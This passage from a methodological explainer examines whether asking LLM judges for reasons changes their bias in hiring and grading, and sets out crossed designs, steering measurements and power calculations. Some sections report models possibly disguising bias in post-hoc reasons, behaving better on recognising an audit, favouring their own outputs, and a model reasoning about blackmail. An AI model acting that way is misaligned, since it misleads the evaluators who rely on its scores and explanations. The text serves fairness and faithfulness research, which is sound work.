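| The direct score shows the real tendency, and the reasons disguise it | Bias moves in a more acceptable direction, and the original tendency remains detectable inside the model |
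| The justified score is the considered judgement | Justified scores are more accurate and depend less on irrelevant details |
| There is no single stance, only tendencies tied to formats | Bias also changes with aspects of the format that have nothing to do with reasons |

#### Disguise

If a model disguised its bias only in the reasons it gave, its score would stay the same. Disguise can explain a reversal only if the model also changes its score to fit acceptable reasons. Benson's idea that a model would need prejudiced language to explain a prejudiced choice is an explanation of this kind, but the racial bias in that test fell only slightly.

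Several results count against this reading. When QwQ reasoned about who would default on a payment, its bias against men became a bias against women, which is hardly more acceptable. Asking Gemini 3 Pro for reasons sharply lowered its scores for Malay men. In the hiring decisions that Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues examined, the unstated racial and gender biases mostly favoured women and Black applicants, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. A model could disguise such favouritism too, but it isn't the prejudice that this reading usually assumes.

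A model might also behave better because it recognises that it is being audited, but the evidence discussed earlier can't distinguish audit recognition from the model treating identical applications alike.

#### Considered judgement

This reading is most plausible for tasks with right answers. Thinking made a Qwen3 judge much more accurate on reasoning problems and less sensitive to irrelevant changes. If reasoning also reversed a bias in such a task, it would make sense to trust the reasoned verdicts more.

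Decisions about people give it less support. A considered judgement should depend less on a person's stated sex or race, but thinking made the models in Pan and colleagues' experiment treat many more matched pairs differently.

Reasoning also doesn't reliably remove self-preference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that a thinking version of Qwen3 had the strongest self-preference on several types of task. When the models judged explanations, its estimated self-preference was 0.540, compared with an average of 0.25. Because this comparison is between different models, something other than thinking could be responsible. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) made a closer comparison, between two reasoning models and an ordinary Qwen model of the same size, and concluded that the reasoning models' self-preference was not necessarily smaller.

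#### Tendencies tied to formats

If a bias depends on the format, many changes besides asking for reasons should be able to alter it. In Popov's experiment, the effect of Claude's name on an exam answer changed sign when the text was uploaded as a file, although Sonnet returned only a number both times. Claude graded code evenly but chose its own company's software kit. The small Qwen model's reversal on list order also fits this reading, since we have little reason to think the model has a view on list positions that its reasons could disguise or refine.

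Some apparent differences between formats come from the way researchers measure bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, a GPT judge called Terra had a score bias of −0.75 towards its own answers on a five-point scale, yet ranked them above 93.7% of their competitors. The score bias compares Terra's scores with other judges' scores, so if Terra scores all answers harshly, it can give its own answers lower scores than other judges do and still rank them near the top.

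Other biases persist across formats, which counts against the strongest version of this reading. Judges favoured work with a human author's name whether they were rating texts, making forced choices or grading code. Nearly all the résumé-screening models scored Chinese men above average, whether or not they gave reasons. Such biases may well reflect something stable about the models or their training.

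Differences between formats seem to best explain the reversals found so far. When QwQ's bias on defaults reversed, it also predicted that far more people would default, so its decisions differed greatly between the two modes. But this explanation is also the easiest to fit to the evidence, because almost any change between formats is consistent with it. It would lose support if a bias measured in one format reliably predicted the bias in many others.

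### Measurements inside the model

Researchers can check a justification by looking at the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. *Inside the Unfair Judge* examined the hidden states of three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. For each type of bias, the researchers compared the hidden state for an answer with the hidden state for the same answer plus a misleading cue, such as a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. The typical difference between the two gives a direction in the space of hidden states.

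They then changed the hidden state directly, a method called steering. Adding the direction for a negative cue made the judge lower its score for an ordinary answer, as though the cue were there. Subtracting the direction when the answer did contain the cue brought the score back close to normal. Random directions of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. This is good evidence that the direction can influence the score, and that evidence doesn't depend on anything the model writes about itself.

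Using the direction for a different type of bias had an effect 2 to 2.5 times smaller than using the correct direction and 2.8 to 4.5 times larger than using a random one. The biases seem to share part of their mechanism.

The hidden state can also help predict when a score is unfair. On three question sets that the researchers hadn't used to find the directions, a simple predictor reached an AUC of 0.82. The AUC is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen unfair score as riskier than a randomly chosen fair one, so guessing would give 0.5. A language model that looked for signs of unfair scoring in the text, without access to the judge's internal activity, reached 0.63. This comparison didn't test how well a justification reveals bias.

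Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues found signs of bias before the reasoning began. They trained a simple linear predictor on the hidden states Llama 3.3 70B produced while reading the prompt. The predictor explained about two-thirds of the variation between question types in how often the model would answer "yes". This supports the idea that some of the later reasoning rationalises an existing lean. But prediction doesn't prove causation, and the researchers suggest steering as the next step.

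This evidence does not yet show which of the three readings is correct. The steering experiments used prompts that asked for no reasoning, so they tested only direct scores. A single tendency behind both formats would be more plausible if the same direction moved justified scores just as much. If it moved only direct scores, the case for separate tendencies would be stronger. The researchers also claim only that the direction is sufficient to bias a score, so other mechanisms may normally contribute too.

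### From causes to a stance

Even a correct account of what caused one score may reveal little about what the model values. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, a note that 87% of reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by an average of 1.56 points out of ten, but a note that 92% had found the answer helpful also lowered the score, by about 0.46 points. Deference to popular opinion could explain the first drop but not the second, and the two together don't fit any simple rule about valuing other people's opinions.

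Different tendencies can also produce the same preference. Chae and colleagues describe an unresolved dispute about self-preference. Some evidence links it to a judge's ability to recognise its own writing, and other evidence suggests that judges favour any familiar text, meaning text whose words they would have found likely. A judge of either kind might explain its choice by saying its own answer was clearer.

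*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes the more practical standard that a faithful explanation should help someone predict how the model will behave on related inputs. An observer sees the model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts its answer to a slightly altered question. The paper argues that models' explanations often improve these predictions.

Someone who read the explanation for the résumé at the start of this section would predict a higher score for a version that included management experience. If the score rose, that reader would have learned something true about the judge from the explanation. But a correct prediction about justified scores wouldn't show that management experience also affects direct scores. The prediction could also be correct even if the candidate's name affects the score and the explanation omits it.

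### What justifications are good for

Justifications are more useful for finding problems with a score than for proving that it is fair. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues similarly conclude that reasoning in general can help people discount an unreliable answer but can't guarantee that an answer is good.

A justification can reveal that a judge has misunderstood its instructions. If a judge calls an answer excellent and then gives it a 5 on a scale where 5 means very poor, it has probably misread the scale. Without the justification, the 5 would just look like a harsh rating. In the experiment with stated nationalities, DeepSeek's explanation suggested that it was rating how well a statement fitted the views expected of a Chinese person, when it was supposed to rate its own agreement. Even a partly accurate explanation would be useful here, because an experimenter could reword the question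 and see whether the scores changed.

People can also check a justification against the item being rated. They can count the characters in an advertisement, look for the letter "e" in a story that should avoid it, or run a program on the input that supposedly breaks it. A false claim in the justification is a good reason to distrust the score, whatever caused it.

Finally, reasons written before the score can change it, so evaluators can influence the score by deciding what the judge must examine first. They can then check that the judge examined it. When Tapwal and colleagues required quotations, verdicts depended far less on labels, at least in small models. Quotations also make omissions easier to spot. If the notes on one résumé cite every gap in the candidate's career and the notes on an identical résumé with a different name cite none, a reader who has both can see the difference, even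 though neither set of notes mentions the name.

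## How to test whether asking for reasons changed the bias

An experimenter can test whether asking for reasons changes how a judge treats the names on résumés by giving it the same matched pairs in every format and measuring how much the rating gap between the names changes.

### A crossed design

The experimenter makes two copies of each résumé that differ only in the name, and the judge scores both copies under three prompts. The prompts are identical except for the last sentence:

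| Format | Last sentence of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Direct | Give a score from 1 to 10 and nothing else. |
| Score-first | Give a score from 1 to 10, then your reasons in two or three sentences. |
| Reasons-first | Give your reasons in two or three sentences, then a score from 1 to 10. |

In this crossed design, every résumé appears with both names in all three formats, which makes six conditions. The score-first conditions let the experimenter separate the effect of asking for reasons from the effect of writing them.

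*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) used a crossed design to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. Its prompts contained either no biasing cue or one of two kinds of cue, and asked for an answer with or without step-by-step reasoning. With only those two answer formats, the study couldn't separate the effect of the instruction to reason from the effect of the reasoning itself.

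The experimenter should send each résumé to the judge in a separate call, because models tend to give equal ratings to candidates they can see are identical. Native reasoning should be off throughout, or the experimenter can run the whole experiment both with and without it.

The judge should also score each copy several times. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise résumés under eight names. They ran every prompt twice, because even greedy decoding doesn't always give the same output. The difference between two runs with the same name shows how much of the difference between two names could be noise.

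The direct and justified calls should run in random order. If all the direct calls ran in the morning and all the justified ones in the afternoon, a change in the provider's system at noon would look like an effect of asking for reasons. Popov randomised his documents and labels in a schedule he saved in advance.

Using only one wording for each format is risky, because the judge may be reacting to that wording rather than to the format. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* used 54 prompt variants, combining three versions of each of three prompt parts with two layouts. Even three or four wordings per format would show whether a shift in bias depends on the phrasing.

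When the judge justifies a score afterward and may revise it, the test also needs a control follow-up that doesn't ask for reasons. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, had models answer yes-or-no questions about medical, scientific and legal texts. They then tested each first answer with three separate follow-ups: a neutral invitation to reconsider, a disagreement from an anonymous assistant, and the same disagreement from an assistant described as a specialist. The neutral follow-up shows how often a model changes its answer just because it is asked again. To test reasons the same way, one follow-up would ask the judge to explain and then confirm or revise its score, and another would only ask it to confirm or revise.

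### Testing the shift itself

Testing each format separately and finding a significant bias in only one doesn't show that the bias changed. In Vohra and Ravikiran's small rerun with native reasoning, for example, the advantage for Black applicants was significant without reasoning (0.075 points) but not with it (0.009).

The shift is 0.009 − 0.075 = −0.066. The published intervals for the two figures imply standard errors of about 0.032 and 0.041. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the shift is

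√(0.032² + 0.041²) ≈ 0.052,

and its 95% interval runs from about −0.17 to +0.04. The data are therefore compatible with a reversal, with no change, and with a slight increase in the advantage.

Several non-significant results can still be evidence of an effect when pooled. Tang and Lin tested whether four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, changed their answers more often when the assistant who disagreed was an expert. The increases ranged from 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points, and none was significant by itself, but the pooled increase was 2.0 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 3.3.

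A crossed design allows a more precise test than comparing two separate intervals. For each résumé *i*, the experimenter calculates

shift*ᵢ* = (A*ᵢ* − B*ᵢ* with reasons) − (A*ᵢ* − B*ᵢ* without reasons),

where A*ᵢ* and B*ᵢ* are the average scores of its two copies, and then tests whether the mean of these shifts differs from zero. Anything that raises or lowers all the scores for one résumé cancels out. Statisticians call this a test of the interaction between name and format.

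Establishing a reversal requires a bias that is clearly positive in one format and clearly negative in the other, with both 95% intervals excluding zero. The shift between formats will then be significant too, but a significant shift alone is not enough, because the bias may only have shrunk or grown. A reader can't apply this test to Qwen 3 8B's reversal on list order, because the table in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* gives no standard errors.

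### How many calls the test needs

Popov planned his experiment with a standard formula for the number of calls in each cell:

*N* = *k* *s*² (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

- *s* is the standard deviation of repeated scores within a cell.
- *d* is the smallest effect that the experimenter wants to detect.
- *z*₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level.
- *z*₂ is 1.282 for 90% power, which is a 90% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* if it exists.
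- *k* depends on how many cells the comparison uses.

The average of *N* independent scores has variance *s*²/*N*, and variances add when we subtract one average from another. The bias in one format is the difference between two cell averages, so its variance is 2*s*²/*N* and *k* = 2. The justification shift uses four cell averages, so its variance is 4*s*²/*N* and *k* = 4.

Popov's pilot gave *s* = 0.536, and he wanted to detect an effect of 0.1 points. For those values:

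- Bias in one format: *N* = 2 × 0.536² × (1.96 + 1.282)² / 0.1² ≈ 604 calls per cell
- Justification shift: *N* = 4 × 0.536² × (1.96 + 1.282)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,208 calls per cell

Measuring the shift takes twice as many calls per cell and twice as many cells, so the total rises from 1,208 to 4,832 calls. Including the score-first format raises it to 7,248. Halving *d* would quadruple any of these totals.

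The right value of *s* depends on the judge and the format, so a pilot should cover every format. Popov's pilot used a different model from his main experiment, and the scores in the main experiment varied much less. Reasons-first scores may vary more than direct ones, as in the earlier résumé example, where the variances were 0 and 0.16 for the direct scores and 0.96 for each set of reasons-first scores. When the variances differ between cells, their sum replaces *ks*². In the example, that sum is 2.08, so detecting a shift of 0.1 would take about 2,186 calls per cell. Detecting the example's actual shift of 0.6 would take 61.

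### Why more calls cannot replace more items

The formula accounts only for the noise from rescoring the same texts. A bias can also vary between texts, as Claude Sonnet 5.5's response to its own name did in Popov's experiment, and repeated calls don't reduce that variation.

Suppose an experimenter uses *J* matched pairs and makes *n* calls per cell for each pair. If the true shift varies between pairs with standard deviation *t*, the standard error of the average shift is

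√(*t*²/*J* + 4*s*²/(*Jn*)).

Increasing *n* shrinks only the second term. The table uses *s* = 0.536 and an assumed *t* of 0.3, which is half the standard deviation of Sonnet's own-label effects across Popov's four documents.

| Matched pairs | Calls per cell for each pair | Total calls | Standard error of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 302 | 4,832 | 0.153 |
| 4 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.150 |
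| 100 | 12 | 4,800 | 0.043 |
| 1,208 | 1 | 4,832 | 0.032 |

Even unlimited calls would barely reduce the standard error with four pairs, but spreading 4,800 calls over 100 pairs reduces it by more than two-thirds.

Popov's second study moved in this direction by using 90 texts and only 12 calls for each combination of text, label and judge, because he saw little value in more calls. The texts came from 30 writing briefs, three per brief, so he treated the brief as the unit of analysis in his main tests. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* went further, using 6,006 job postings with four pairs each, for a total of 24,024 pairs.

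The test should also include different kinds of questions. When Tang and Lin used all their questions, the expert label made Claude Sonnet 4 change its answer 2.6 percentage points more often. Without the legal questions, the label made it change its answer 2.5 points less often. Adding more legal questions would have made the overall estimate more precise without revealing this difference.

### How a hiring audit produced a false reversal

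A large, precisely estimated effect can still be false if the groups being compared contain different items. In Vohra and Ravikiran's main hiring experiment, Black applicants scored slightly higher than White ones. When the researchers reworded the instructions, one analysis gave a gap of −0.32 (−0.42 to −0.22), apparently in standard deviations, so the new wording seemed to have turned a small advantage into a large penalty.

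The main experiment paired every résumé with every name, but the smaller wording experiment used only some of the combinations, and its schedule accidentally tied names to résumés. In a simplified version, there are 12 résumés and 40 names, and the names rotate through four racial groups. The first call uses résumé 1 and name 1, the second uses résumé 2 and name 2, and each list starts again when it runs out. Because 12 and 40 are both multiples of 4, résumé 1 appears only with names 1, 5, 9 and so on, which all belong to the same group.

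In the actual experiment, the Black names appeared on weaker résumés, so the gap existed before the wording changed. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the apparent effect shrank from −0.32 to −0.01. Repeating the experiment with every group appearing equally often on each résumé gave an effect of +0.01.

Comparing direct scores from one set of résumés with justified scores from another would cause the same error. Missing answers can cause it even in a balanced design. If a judge refuses to explain its scores for some of the weaker résumés under name A, those résumés drop out and the average justified score for name A rises. Nghiem and colleagues avoided this by discarding all eight versions of a summary if any version failed their checks. Experimenters who do this should also report how often each group's answers were missing in each format, since a difference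 in refusals may itself be a bias.

### Controls that isolate the cause

A significant shift in measured bias shows that the format had an effect, but not which aspect of the format caused it. Asking for reasons gives the judge an extra instruction, makes it write more text before the score, and puts specific claims about the candidate into that text.

#### Filler as long as the reasons

To test the effect of length, the experimenter can add a format in which the judge writes unrelated text, about as long as its reasons, before giving the score. If the bias shifts as much as it does when the judge gives reasons, the content of the reasons probably isn't responsible.

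Researchers have used filler text to study accuracy. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) replaced a model's reasoning with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning collected for that question. In *The Curse of CoT* (2025), models counted down to one or recited 14 lines of Shakespeare before answering. The extra distance between the prompt's examples and the answer made the models less accurate. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) found that more detailed reasoning improved accuracy, but filler of the same length did not.

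Filler text can itself affect the results. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on multiplication problems and found that meaningless text could improve a model's answers, depending on the kind of filler, the prompt and the task. Some filler also made Qwen3.5-397B stop using its short answer format. Tang and Lin padded their main prompts with sentences such as "Take a moment to consider the excerpt before responding", which is itself an instruction. They consider a later comparison without padding their cleanest test.

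An experimenter should therefore use at least two kinds of filler and check that they give similar results. These studies didn't measure bias between matched pairs, so using filler to explain why bias shifts when a model is asked for reasons is only a proposal.

#### Reasons swapped between the two copies

The name on a résumé can affect either of the two draws described earlier, the reasons or the score that follows them. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) found evidence that a model's initial belief about an answer influences both steps. Swapping the reasons between two copies of a résumé that differ only in the name could separate the two effects.

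Let *s*(B, *r*_A) be the average score for copy B when the judge has to continue from reasons that it wrote about copy A. The reasons-first bias, *s*(A, *r*_A) − *s*(B, *r*_B), then splits into two parts:

[*s*(A, *r*_A) − *s*(B, *r*_A)] + [*s*(B, *r*_A) − *s*(B, *r*_B)].

Only the name changes inside the left bracket, and only the reasons change inside the right one. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) describes the general method, causal mediation analysis, which calls these parts the direct and indirect effects. (This use of "direct" has nothing to do with direct scores.)

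In the original résumé example, the left part is zero. Now suppose that "gaps" reasons lead to a 6 for A but a 6.5 for B, while "strengths" reasons still lead to an 8 for both. The average ratings are 6.8 for A, 7.4 for B, and 7.1 for B with A's reasons. The total bias is −0.6, of which −0.3 comes from the name and −0.3 from the reasons.

The split between the effect of the reasons and the effect of the name can depend on which copy receives the swapped reasons. In this example, A with B's reasons averages 7.2, which puts the effect of the reasons at −0.4 and the effect of the name at −0.2. A report should give the split for both swaps.

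Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment to this one in *Thought Branches*. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and chose 40 cases in which it gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied its reasoning, sentence by sentence, into a prompt that had no hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, which shows that the reasoning carried the hint's influence.

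Macar and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants, using eight prompts that produced a mixture of "yes" and "no" answers. On average, the kinds of sentences in its reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the difference in its decisions between Black women and White men. But that estimate comes from a regression, so it may reflect correlation rather than causation, and the effect was significant for only five of the eight résumés.

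*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) randomly matched explanations with claims to check that a model was reading the explanations. The model's accuracy fell to about chance. This is a cruder test than swapping reasons within matched pairs of people, which remains a proposal.

The main risk is that pasted text may affect the judge less than text it would have written itself. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences, or sentences from other contexts, into a model's reasoning about blackmail, its decisions changed little. Sentences the model generated at that point had much larger effects. This should be less of a problem for matched pairs, because the copies are nearly identical, so the judge could plausibly have written either set of reasons about either copy.

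Pasting in reasons could itself affect the score, so the experimenter should also paste each copy's own reasons back in for comparison. The reasons must not reveal the original name or sex. Nghiem and colleagues told their models to refer to every applicant neutrally, and 99.6% of the summaries left out the first name.

#### Fixed reasons for a fresh judge

Another way to isolate the second step is to give a fresh judge the same written reasons for both copies. If the judge still scores the copies differently, differences in the reasons can't be the cause. Tang and Lin did this with author labels, attributing the same two-sentence argument to either an anonymous assistant or a specialist. The specialist label made three models change their answers 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points more often.

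Alternatively, the judge can be given the reasons but not the résumé, to test whether the reasons themselves are biased. Nghiem and colleagues did this with the last sentence of their summaries, which explained how well the applicant suited the job. Two models, Gemma and GPT-4o mini, scored applicants from 1 to 10 using either the full résumé or that sentence alone.

With the full résumé, some racial and gender groups scored consistently higher than others. With the sentence alone, that pattern disappeared or became negligible, but scores for the same applicant varied more between names, which an average across groups would not show. The eight versions differed by at least two points in 14.0% of cases for GPT-4o mini, up from 5.4% with the full résumé, and in 20.6% for Gemma, up from 8.1%.

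The names don't account for all of that variation. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name greatly altered the sentence's tone, rerunning the model with the same name also greatly altered it. The comparison also lacks a judge that reads the résumé and writes its own reasons, so it doesn't measure a justification shift.

Giving a model reasons can shift its scores so far that they hide a bias. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had 17 models rate how plausible an answer was from 1 to 5, with and without arguments written by GPT-4o. Favourable arguments raised the average rating by about 0.6 points, while unfavourable ones lowered it by about 1.2 points for OpenAI's models and 0.8 for the others. If unfavourable reasons lower the ratings of both copies of a résumé to the bottom of the scale, the gap between them will disappear even if the model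 is biased. Supplying both kinds of argument together changed the average in the study by no more than 0.22 points, so balanced reasons are safer.

The exact wording of the supplied reasons might also matter. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) used a paraphrase control, in which a small model rewrote each step of the reasoning but kept every name and number. If a paraphrase removes the effect on the bias, the effect came from the phrasing.

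#### An irrelevant detail as a placebo

Pairs that differ in something with no social meaning show how much a small edit alone changes a score. Besides their hobby comparison, Vohra and Ravikiran compared arbitrary groups of names from the same race and gender to estimate how often their method would find bias where there was none. Tapwal and colleagues included placebo labels in their tests of judges that explained their choices.

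Testing a placebo, such as a changed hobby, in all three formats would show whether reasoning makes the model more sensitive to sex in particular or to wording in general, which Pan and colleagues' experiment left open. Suppose that, when it reasons, the model rates the two versions differently in 8% of pairs that differ in sex and 8% of pairs that differ in a hobby. Reasoning has then probably made it more sensitive to wording in general. If the figures are 8% and 2%, sex affects the ratings more than an arbitrary detail does. The studies above provide the placebos, but using them to test a justification shift is a proposal.

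### What to report

A report should include the exact prompt for each format, including the output instructions. The mathematics grading study asked for the score first, which readers can learn only from its printed prompt. The report should also state the order in which the score and reasons appeared in the judge's output, since a judge may not follow its instructions.

The native reasoning setting needs the same care. Reporting "default settings" is too vague, because the default can include reasoning, as it did for the models that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested at low and medium effort. Recording only the requested setting is not enough either, because a model can reason even when the experimenter didn't request it. Vohra and Ravikiran checked every call for thinking tokens and found that the system running Kimi K3 added thinking whenever they forced the model to return its answer through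 a software tool, so they let the model choose whether to use the tool.

The report should give both groups' average scores and the measured bias with its interval for each format, and then the shift in bias between formats with its interval. It should also give the number of items, calls per item and missing answers. Publishing the individual scores would let others check that both groups had the same résumés and recalculate the intervals with the résumé as the unit.
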